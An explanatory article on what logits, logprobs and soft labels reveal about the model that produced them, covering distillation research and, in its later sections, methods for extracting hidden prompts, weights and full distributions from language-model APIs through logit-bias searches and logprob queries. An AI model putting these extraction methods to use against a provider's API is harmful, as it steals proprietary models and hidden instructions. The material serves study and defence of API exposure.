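# What non-target logits and soft labels reveal about the model that produced them

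## What a model returns besides its answer

A model that picks one answer from a set, such as an image classifier or a language model, first computes a score for every answer in the set. The user normally sees only the chosen answer. A provider that offers the model through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which other software sends inputs and receives replies) must decide which scores, if any, to return with the answer. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who work with Google's models, recommends using the scores to send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer and to accept a classification only when the model's confidence passes a set level.

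The scores that a model gives to the answers it did not choose depend on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data, and the whole input, including any instructions that the provider keeps from the user. An outsider who collects enough of these scores can sometimes use them to infer something about the weights, the data or the hidden instructions.

### From scores to probabilities

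*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a classifier is far more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Suppose a classifier has only these three classes, and its raw scores for the photograph, called *logits*, are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. The *target* is the correct or chosen class, here BMW, and the other two classes are *non-target*.

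*Softmax* is the function that turns a list of logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all classes:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a number that divides every logit before it is exponentiated. At the usual temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 54.6 and 2.7, so BMW gets almost all of the probability. A temperature of 4 reduces the logits to 2, 1 and 0.25, which makes the probabilities more even.

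| Class | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Natural logarithm of that probability | Probability at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 8 | 0.981 | −0.019 | 0.649 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.018 | −4.019 | 0.239 |
| Carrot | 1 | 0.001 | −7.019 | 0.113 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes or add information, since both probability columns come from the same three logits. But a higher temperature makes small probabilities less likely to be rounded to zero. An interface that rounded to two decimals would report the carrot as 0.00 at temperature 1 and as 0.11 at temperature 4.

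The *hard label* for this photograph is the single word "BMW". A *soft label* gives a probability for every class, so it also shows that the model gave garbage truck twenty times the probability of carrot. Soft labels are useful for training other models. In *distillation*, a *student* model learns to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher* model on a set of inputs. Hinton and colleagues had both models compute softmax at the same high temperature during this training, then returned the student to temperature 1. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025), the student is usually trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' softened outputs. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

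Hinton and colleagues described the probabilities of wrong answers as "a side-effect of the learning"; the information they carry beyond the top answer is called dark knowledge. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a competitor can attempt it using only API replies. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) mentions this as a possible reason why most language-model APIs withhold full outputs, after the simpler reason that full outputs are large and expensive to send.

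### What softmax removes

Add 100 to every logit in the example, so that they become 108, 104 and 101. Every exponential grows by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\,e^{z_i}}{e^c\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities stay at 0.981, 0.018 and 0.001. Someone who sees only the probabilities therefore cannot tell whether the logits were 8, 4 and 1 or 108, 104 and 101. The gaps between the logits do survive. At temperature 1, the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and the table shows it: the logarithms fall by 4 and then by 3, exactly as the logits do. (At another temperature the gaps come out divided by that temperature, so the observer has to know it to restore the scale.)

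Probabilities thus determine the logits up to one additive constant. Finlayson and colleagues picture parallel diagonal lines in the space of logits, where all points on a line give the same distribution. By convention, they fix the constant by subtracting the average log probability from each log probability. In the example this gives 3.67, −0.33 and −3.33, the same as subtracting the average logit from the logits 8, 4 and 1.

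A provider that returns probabilities instead of logits therefore withholds only one number per prediction, however long the list of probabilities is. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding in computer arithmetic can expose even that number when callers are allowed to add their own amounts to the logits.

### One distribution for every token

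A language model works through text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its possible answers at each step are all the tokens in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation in two stages. First, the body of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Then a final weight matrix, the *output layer*, turns this vector into one logit per token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

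Carlini and colleagues give a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. With the larger vocabulary, the model computes fifty million probabilities for a 500-token reply, and the reader sees none of them. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. Its length, called the model's *hidden dimension*, is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The logits therefore cannot vary independently of each other, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to reconstruct the output layer.

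APIs usually report a token's probability as a *logprob*, its natural logarithm. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. Dong illustrates the format with a model classifying the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The chosen token, "Neutral", has a logprob of −0.0214, followed by "Positive" at −4.8219 and "Negative" at −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. They add up to about 99%, so roughly 1% of the probability lies on tokens the reply does not list.

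### Levels of exposure

Interfaces differ in how much of this they pass on. If BMW, garbage truck and carrot were the entire vocabulary of a very small language model, the choices would look like this:

| Exposure level | What one reply contains |
|---|---|
| Full vector | BMW 0.981, garbage truck 0.018, carrot 0.001 |
| Top-k logprobs (here k = 2) | BMW −0.019, garbage truck −4.019 |
| Logprob of the chosen token | BMW −0.019 |
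| Chosen token, with adjustable logit bias | BMW, unless the caller's bias makes another token win |
| Chosen token alone | BMW |

*Logit bias* is a setting that lets the caller add a number to the logit of a chosen token, for instance to ban a word or force one. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists permitted values from −100 to 100. It also describes a separate setting that returns the logprobs of up to 20 of the most likely tokens, though support varies by model. Anyone who runs a model with published weights can get full vectors. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned them in 2024, and some providers have since cut back on top-k logprobs too, as *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) documents.

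The table ranks the levels by what a single reply contains, which is a poor guide to what a caller can learn from many queries. At the fourth level, the caller sees no probabilities but can still estimate the gap between two logits. If a bias of 3.9 on garbage truck leaves the answer at BMW and a bias of 4.1 changes it, the gap is between 3.9 and 4.1. The caller can then repeat the exercise for the carrot. The third level returns more in a single reply, but it gives only one number per prompt, and the caller can't query the other tokens unless logit bias is also available.

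If a model samples its answers according to their probabilities, even the chosen token alone reveals something about the distribution. At temperature 1, the carrot would turn up about once in 1,100 replies. If the caller can raise the temperature to 2, the maximum in OpenAI's interface, it turns up about once in 39, and counting answers becomes a workable but crude way to estimate the distribution. An exposure level therefore has to include the controls that a caller can adjust.

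### What may leak, and how to test for it

The most direct concern is that a model's outputs may reveal its weights and architecture. *Model extraction* means recovering a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour from its answers to queries. Carlini and colleagues distinguish building a copy that performs as well as the original on some task from building one that gives the same outputs on every input. Checking recovered parameters requires the true values, so they first tested their method on models with public weights and then worked with OpenAI to confirm it on closed models.

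The basic question about training data is whether a particular record was in the training set. Deciding this from a model's outputs is called *membership inference*. Testing a membership inference method requires records known to be in the training set and comparable records known to be outside it. A method that flags most members still doesn't distinguish them from non-members if it flags both equally often.

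The input can leak as well. Many products put secret instructions before the user's message. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts from next-token probabilities, then tested it on prompts it had not seen in training.

The last kind of leak reveals a model's *dispositions*, its lasting tendencies, such as a preference or a harmful habit. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a teacher's disposition from outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests for this by training the student on such outputs, asking it a question such as "What is your favourite colour?", and checking whether the teacher's favourite has become a more probable answer.

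A related experiment with image classifiers shows that a model's outputs can carry information about a task even when they have no role in it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts how Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra logits with no assigned meaning. A student trained only on those three logits classified over half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The teacher's training objective did not include the extra logits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that they changed during training only because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit logits.

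If an interface passes one of these tests, that is only weak evidence that it would pass the others. Morris and colleagues' method recovers a prompt from the distribution at a single position and isn't designed to recover the weights. Carlini and colleagues' method needs thousands of distributions from arbitrary prompts, and it recovers part of the weights but nothing about other users' inputs. An interface could block one method and still be vulnerable to the other.

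### Information that is present and information that an outsider can extract

An output can contain a secret that nobody is able to read from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In the standard theory of information, which puts no limit on the observer's computing power, the messages hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans. An observer who cannot break the cipher gets next to nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $V$ of prediction methods that the observer can actually use:

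$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here, $X$ would be the model's output and $Y$ the secret. $H_V$ is the lowest average prediction error, measured as negative log-probability, that any method in $V$ achieves. Methods predict without the output in the first term and with it in the second. If $V$ contains every possible method, the formula reduces to the standard measure.

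A model's logits can contain more information about a hidden prompt than a recovery method extracts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden vectors in a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. The output layer normally preserves the difference, because it maps the hidden vector linearly into a much longer list and, in the larger models that Carlini and colleagues examined, collapses none of its dimensions. In exact arithmetic, a full logit vector therefore almost always identifies the entire prompt. Recovering the prompt is harder. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden vectors at every position of the prompt, and they left efficient recovery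 from the last one alone to future work. Morris and colleagues used the full next-token probabilities of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and reconstructed 27% of prompts exactly. That figure measures one method from 2023, so the failures are not evidence that the information was missing.

The number of API calls needed to obtain one full distribution also depends on the method. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated about 800,000 calls with logit bias and no logprobs. With the top five logprobs, the estimate was 20,000, or 25,000 for a version that avoids numerical errors. A caller who had already mapped the range of outputs the model can produce would need only about 800. All of these methods recover the same distribution. By the same estimates, the mapping costs around $500 if the API returns five logprobs, and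 whoever pays for it can share the result with others.

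## How much the probabilities of wrong answers carry

Distillation can serve as a measuring instrument. Train several students that share an architecture and a set of inputs, and vary only the labels. If one kind of label makes students more accurate than another, or more like the teacher, then the difference between the labels must be responsible, provided that it exceeds the normal variation between training runs. For the BMW photograph at temperature 4, four useful kinds of label look like this:

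| Label | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot | What it keeps of the teacher's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft label | 0.649 | 0.239 | 0.113 | Everything |
| Soft label with shuffled non-target values | 0.649 | 0.113 | 0.239 | The probabilities, but not which wrong class each belongs to |
| Smoothed label made without a teacher | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Nothing |
| Hard label from the dataset | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

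The gap between students trained on full labels and those trained on shuffled labels shows the value of knowing which wrong answers the teacher found plausible. Shuffled labels still follow the teacher's confidence from image to image, but smoothed labels don't, so the gap between those two shows the value of that confidence. Any advantage of smoothed labels over hard ones comes only from their softness.

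### The digit that the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They shifted the 60,000 training images at random by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The student never saw a shifted image, so the soft labels apparently carried some of what the teacher had learned from the shifted images.

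The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3 only from the small probabilities the teacher gave it as a wrong answer for other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It made 206 errors in all, 133 of them on threes.

Most of these errors came from the student's bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that logit for every image. The bias was too low because 3 had never been the right answer. Raising it by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors and the errors on threes to 14, so the student got 98.6% of threes right. The change also added 22 errors on other digits, and Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, changing a single constant could not have taught the student what a 3 looks like.

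A harsher version used only images of 7s and 8s. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test set, but lowering its biases for those two digits by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%. Queries about a few classes can therefore also reveal how a provider's model treats other classes.

### Why distillation uses a high temperature

Hinton and colleagues point out that a teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse these probabilities for another 2. The ratios show whether each 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. At temperature 1, though, probabilities this small have almost no effect on the student's training.

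Write $z_i$ for the student's logits and $v_i$ for the teacher's, and $q_i$ and $p_i$ for the probabilities that they produce at temperature $T$. Training lowers the cross-entropy $C$, which differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence only by an amount that the student can't change. Its slope with respect to one student logit is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

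If $T$ is large compared with the logits, then $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. For $N$ classes, the student's probability is then roughly

$$q_i \approx \frac{T + z_i}{NT + \sum_j z_j}$$

and the teacher's has the same form, with $v$ in place of $z$. Now centre both lists by subtracting the average logit from each entry, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Both sums become zero, and the slope reduces to

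$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

This is the derivative of $\frac{1}{2}(z_i - v_i)^2$ with respect to $z_i$, up to a constant factor. At high temperature, distillation therefore amounts to matching the teacher's centred logits by least squares. Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with hard labels because of the factor $1/T^2$.

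In this limit, an error in the carrot logit counts as much as an equal error in the BMW logit, but at temperature 1 it counts for far less. Suppose a student's logits are all correct except that carrot is 3 instead of 1. The slope for carrot is then about 0.006. If the only error is instead that BMW is 6 rather than 8, the slope for BMW is about 0.106 in size, nearly nineteen times as large.

When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. They suggest that very negative logits may be noisy because the teacher's training hardly constrains them, so a small student does better to ignore them.

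### Separating the target from the rest

The omitted-digit experiment isolates the non-target probabilities by leaving out a class. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, isolated them algebraically instead. Let $t$ be the target, and let $\hat p_i = p_i/(1-p_t)$ be the teacher's probability for wrong class $i$ as a share of everything it gives to wrong classes. Define $\hat q_i$ in the same way for the student. For each wrong class,

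$$\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \log\frac{\hat p_i}{\hat q_i} + \log\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}$$

The last term is the same for all wrong classes, so it can join the target's own contribution. The divergence then splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}}_{\text{target versus rest}} + (1-p_t)\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq t}\hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{\hat q_i}}_{\text{among wrong classes}}$$

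The factor $1-p_t$ makes the second part almost zero when the teacher is confident. In the BMW example, the factor is 0.019 at temperature 1 and 0.351 at temperature 4. A student that gives BMW the same probability as the teacher does, but divides the remainder equally between garbage truck and carrot, has a loss of about 0.009 at temperature 1 and 0.023 at temperature 4. The loss grows much less than the factor because the teacher's own split moves closer to the student's, from 95:5 to 68:32. Multiplying by $T^2$ raises the loss at temperature 4 to 0.37.

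Zhao and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using each part of the loss alone and both together. All students also learned from hard labels. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Teacher and student | Hard labels only | Both parts | Target versus rest | Among wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32×4, ResNet8×4 | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
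| ResNet32×4, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The non-target part alone did better than the complete loss in three of the four pairs. Some of that advantage may come from extra weight, since the researchers gave each isolated part a weight of 1, which removed the small factor $1-p_t$ from the non-target part. The target part was useless or harmful by itself, but adding it to the non-target part helped on harder material. The gain was 1.51 points for ResNet8×4 under heavy image distortion and 0.64 points when 30% of the training labels were noisy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the student learns how difficult an image is from the teacher's confidence in the target.

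They also applied the non-target loss to only half of the training images. The half on which the teacher was most confident gave 74.23%, the other half gave 73.96%, and all images together gave 74.26%. The probabilities of wrong answers can therefore be informative even when the teacher is very confident, so an outsider who collects full distributions has no reason to skip the easy images. Mansourian and colleagues report that most later logit distillation methods also split the loss in some way.

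### The case that soft labels mostly regularise

These results don't establish that the identity of the wrong classes matters. Soft labels could also help by *regularisation*, which means changing training to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Or they could act as weights, with ambiguous images influencing the student less because the teacher is less confident about them.

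Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, tested both ideas with students that had the same architecture as their teachers. One group of students learned from soft labels with shuffled non-target values. Another learned from hard labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's confidence. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of the DenseNet network. The teachers had learned from hard labels, so their column is also the baseline.

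| DenseNet | Teacher | Full soft labels | Shuffled non-target values | Hard labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Shuffling preserved between 26% and 61% of the improvement, so a good part of the benefit did not depend on which wrong class received which probability. Weighting helped the two smaller networks, did nothing for the third and harmed the largest. The percentages are rough because results vary with the random seed. When Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from the smallest teacher with a different seed, its error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%. Compared with that student, shuffling raised the error by only 0.23 points.

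A stronger challenge came from Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. *Label smoothing* replaces a hard label with a mixture of that label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The label smoothing loss has the same form as the distillation loss, except that a uniform distribution replaces the teacher's. Yuan and colleagues therefore built an artificial teacher that gives 99% probability to the correct class, divides the rest equally among the other classes, and then softens the result with a high temperature. This teacher contains no information about which classes resemble each other. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 68.38% to 70.88%, compared with 71.05% for a real teacher and 69.32% for ordinary label smoothing.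 ShuffleNetV2, another small network, reached 72.09% with the artificial teacher and 72.05% with the real one.

Yuan and colleagues also stopped training a real teacher after one pass through the data, when its accuracy was only 15.48%, and it still improved MobileNetV2 by 2.27 points. This result is less telling because guessing would give 1%, so the teacher may already have learned the coarse resemblances between classes.

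The results with the artificial teacher prove that a student's higher accuracy alone isn't evidence that any information passed from the teacher. Real soft labels may still carry information that a student can learn.

### Traits that came from a particular teacher

Erasing the resemblances between classes from a teacher's logits would do no harm if only softness mattered. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that training the teacher with label smoothing erases them. Smoothing pushes each image towards an equal distance from all the wrong classes. This removes almost all the information that an unsmoothed network retains about, for example, how much a particular poodle looks like a tench, a fish.

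On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Müller and colleagues found that students of an ordinary teacher outperformed students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, at every temperature they tried. Label smoothing made the teachers more accurate, but their students did no better than those trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. On MNIST, smoothing also lowered the teacher's error, from 0.67% to 0.59%, but raised the student's, from 0.74% to 0.91%. The MNIST comparison is less clean because smoothing replaced another regularisation method, so two things changed at once.

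*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the practical lesson, arguing that smoothing helps to separate classes that are hard to tell apart and that this usually outweighs the information it erases. How much a model's non-target scores reveal thus depends partly on how its provider trained it, and probably on its size. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared small and large teachers and found that the large ones spread the non-target probability more evenly, although the highest values stayed on nearly the same classes. Its illustrations use a single image per dataset.

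Some of this information is not specific to the teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) made soft labels from the pattern of which classes a network confuses when it has no teacher. That pattern partly overlapped with the average soft labels of a real teacher, and an outsider could obtain the overlapping part from their own model. A class average can't show how individual images vary, such as a 2 that looks like a 3 and a 2 that looks like a 7.

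The best evidence that soft labels carry something specific to one teacher is in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* by Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022). They trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours until it gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5% of the time. The students trained only on unaltered photographs. A student without a teacher gave consistent answers for 71.3% of images, compared with 82.1% for a student trained to match the teacher's soft labels. The student's score was considerably lower when its teacher had not trained on altered colours.

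To test whether soft labels have to come from a teacher, Ojha and colleagues trained a student on labels made from the correct answers plus random noise. These labels raised the student's accuracy from 70.04% to 70.49% but barely increased its consistency under colour changes. Softness can therefore explain part of the gain in accuracy, as Yuan and colleagues argue, but very little of the consistency that a student inherits from its teacher.

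Other traits passed on as well:

- **Weak spots.** Ojha and colleagues altered images so that they fooled a particular teacher. On CIFAR-100 these images fooled an independent ShuffleNet-V1 31% of the time and a distilled one 49%. In a separate test on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, images made to fool an unrelated network didn't produce such a gap.
- **Knowledge of unseen material.** One student had never trained on photographs from the collection Caltech-101, which its teacher knew. Distillation on other collections raised its accuracy there from 54% to 72%.
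- **Bias.** A student that classified faces about equally well across racial groups became more accurate overall after distillation, but gained less for a group on which its teacher was weak.

In one test, the distilled student was slightly less accurate than an independent one (69.23% against 70.03%), but images that fooled the teacher still fooled the distilled student more often than the independent one. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, an older design for images.

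Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance with a two-class linear classifier. A hard label gives only the side of the boundary a point lies on, and many boundaries fit the same labels. The teacher's score also gives the point's distance from the boundary, so each example provides an equation in the weights and bias. With $m$ input features, $m+1$ suitably independent examples determine all the weights and the bias, so the student recovers the teacher exactly. Exact recovery is not guaranteed for deep networks, which are not linear.

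The example has only two classes, so its soft label contains a single free number, the teacher's confidence. In the experiments, the students matched whole soft labels. The results show that soft labels transmit a teacher's particular traits, but not how much of this is due to the teacher's confidence and how much to its ranking of the wrong answers. The omitted-digit experiment separates the two more cleanly, as does the later work in which students learned from logits with no assigned meaning.

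### Accuracy and agreement are different measurements

Most of the dispute about regularisation concerns accuracy, but finding out what a student received from its teacher requires comparing their predictions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls the match between the two *fidelity*. It measures fidelity by how often both models give the same top answer and by the average KL divergence between their predictions, which also takes the wrong classes into account.

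Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 network into another of the same architecture on CIFAR-100. The student became more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had not copied the teacher perfectly. As they added more training images for the student, its fidelity to the teacher rose and its accuracy fell. Someone who measured transfer by accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the student was learning less from the teacher.

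Two models can agree often simply because both are accurate. Suppose three independent models are right on 95%, 75% and 55% of test cases. The first and second must agree on at least 70% of cases, while the first and third can agree on at most 60%. The second model agrees more with the first because it is more accurate than the third, even though it learned nothing from the first. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a second student by the same procedure from an independent teacher. Only the extra agreement between a student and its own teacher counts as transfer.

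*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied controls of this kind to more than 4,000 image, sound and text models. One control replaced the teacher's output with a uniform distribution, which makes all classes equally likely. Another used an independent model that started from the same initial weights as the teacher but saw the data in a different order. The uniform distribution frequently gave the largest improvement in accuracy, which supports Yuan and colleagues. Distillation produced a statistically significant increase in agreement with the teacher in some settings, but the increase was often small.

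When the increase was substantial, it was usually greater on inputs that the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, since a student may copy its teacher's faults more closely than its strengths. It also suggests checking for a leak by looking at shared mistakes. These are better evidence of where a model's behaviour came from, because two good models will agree on most correct answers without any contact.

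### What changes when the student has little data

In most of these experiments, teacher and student trained on the same images, which left the student little to gain. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, gave the student only a fraction of the teacher's data. For CIFAR-100, the accuracy with hard labels and the changes in percentage points were:

| Share of the teacher's data | Hard labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
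|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44 | +0.48 | +9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36 | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21 | +0.48 | +16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66 | +0.60 | +8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42 | +0.47 | +2.12 |

Label smoothing added about half a point throughout. Distillation added fifty times as much as smoothing when the student had a tenth of the data, because the teacher's outputs reflected images that the student had never seen. Researchers had been comparing the two methods under the conditions in the table's bottom row, which largely explains why smoothing seemed to account adequately for distillation. An outsider who queries a commercial model is more likely to face conditions like those near the top of the table, with few labelled examples and access to a model that has learned from many.

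Lanzillotta and colleagues also replaced the teacher's soft labels with only its top answers, and the gains shrank, especially when data were scarce. The students that gained the most accuracy also tended to agree most with the teacher, although none agreed with it completely. Stanton and colleagues' finding that fidelity can reduce accuracy therefore appears to apply only to students with plenty of data.

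The experiment rules out plain label smoothing as a full explanation. But it has no students trained on shuffled labels, so it can't show how much of the 25 points depends on which wrong classes get the probability and how much on the teacher's confidence. The role of temperature is also unsettled. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, higher temperatures helped students when data were scarce, but Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced students' agreement with the teacher.

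### Language models and truncated lists

The findings from image classifiers hold only partly for language models. Distillation also helped Lanzillotta and colleagues' small language models predict text from books when data were limited. But in the image experiments, distillation made the students' internal features more like the teacher's, whereas the distilled language models' features were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without one. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between a language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance, and on two sets of arithmetic problems the correlation was negative. A language model can therefore benefit substantially from distillation without closely resembling its teacher.

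Full soft labels take up a lot of storage because language models have large vocabularies. An obvious way to save space is to keep only the top k probabilities. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that this gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In the BMW example with k = 2, carrot would have a probability of zero every time, so repetition would not correct the error. Students trained this way performed worse, and their confidence was less reliable.

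Anshumann and colleagues instead keep a random sample of tokens and weight them so that the average over many draws equals the teacher's distribution. This requires storing far fewer values than the top-k method. For models of 300 million to 3 billion parameters, it performed nearly as well as distillation from full distributions and added less than 10% overhead to ordinary training.

An interface that returns only a sampled answer offers a cruder version of the same thing. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label:

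$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

On average, answers drawn at temperature 1 give a student the same training signal as the full soft label at that temperature, but the signal is much noisier because unlikely answers, such as the carrot, are rarely drawn. An interface that always returns the most probable answer gives no such signal, because every reply is "BMW".

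## Recovering probabilities that an interface withholds

An interface that returns only the chosen token ranks near the bottom of the exposure table. But if callers can set a logit bias, they can measure the gap between the top token's logit and every other token's, and reconstruct the full probability vector from those gaps. An assessor therefore has to establish what a caller could infer from the interface and how much effort that would take, as well as what the interface returns.

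### Searching for the smallest bias

Morris and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always returned the token with the highest logit after the bias was added. For each token, their algorithm doubles a small bias until the model returns that token, then repeatedly halves the interval containing the smallest bias that works. Suppose the search for "garbage truck" starts at 0.75. Biases of 0.75, 1.5 and 3 are too small, but 6 is enough. Testing 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125 then narrows the interval to between 3.75 and 4.125, and each further query halves it.

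Once the caller has all the gaps, they can recover the probabilities by applying softmax to the negated gaps. Gaps of 0, 4 and 7 give probabilities of 0.981, 0.018 and 0.001.

The number of queries is the size of the vocabulary times the number of bits of precision. For 100,000 tokens, gaps of up to 100 and a precision of one millionth, each token takes about 27 halvings, for a total of about 2.7 million queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 calls for this case, which fits a base-10 logarithm, but halving requires base 2. Chen and Gong ran such a search on a tiny model with 512 tokens and needed about 14,000 queries per input, which is also about 27 per token. The searches for different tokens are independent, so a caller can run them in parallel.

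Biasing many tokens at once takes far fewer queries. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens per query. Learning which of about 300 candidates won gives up to 8.2 bits, compared with one bit when only a single token competes with the leader. It also shows that the winner's biased logit is at least as high as every other, which narrows the possible range of many logits at once. By choosing biases that gave all the candidates a similar chance of winning, Carlini and colleagues needed only 3.7 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, or 370,000 queries for 100,000 tokens.

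The calculated lower limit for this precision is about 3.0 queries per logit, assuming that the logits are independent. They are not, so a caller who has already mapped a model's range of outputs needs to search only about as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. With 4,096 hidden dimensions, even the simple search then takes about 110,000 queries per distribution.

An evaluator can legitimately use the same technique to test whether a classifier's confidence is reliable when the API doesn't report any. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes adding a bias of 50 to the answer tokens A and B, so that the model practically has to choose one of them. The choice shows whether a hidden score lies above or below a threshold. In a check on models with public weights, every reply was A or B and agreed with the score.

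### Adding one reported logprob

A token's gap alone doesn't give its probability, because softmax also requires the gaps of all the other tokens. But if the API reports the leader's logprob, the caller can subtract the gap from it to get the token's logprob. For garbage truck, this is −0.019 − 4 = −4.019. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API offers everything this requires. Finding one token's probability therefore takes about 27 queries instead of hundreds of thousands.

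Carlini and colleagues showed that the search is unnecessary if the API calculates logprobs after applying the bias. They considered an interface that reports only the top token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. Lowering another token $t$'s logit by 1 doesn't change which token is on top, but it makes the top token slightly more probable, because softmax redistributes the probability that $t$ loses.

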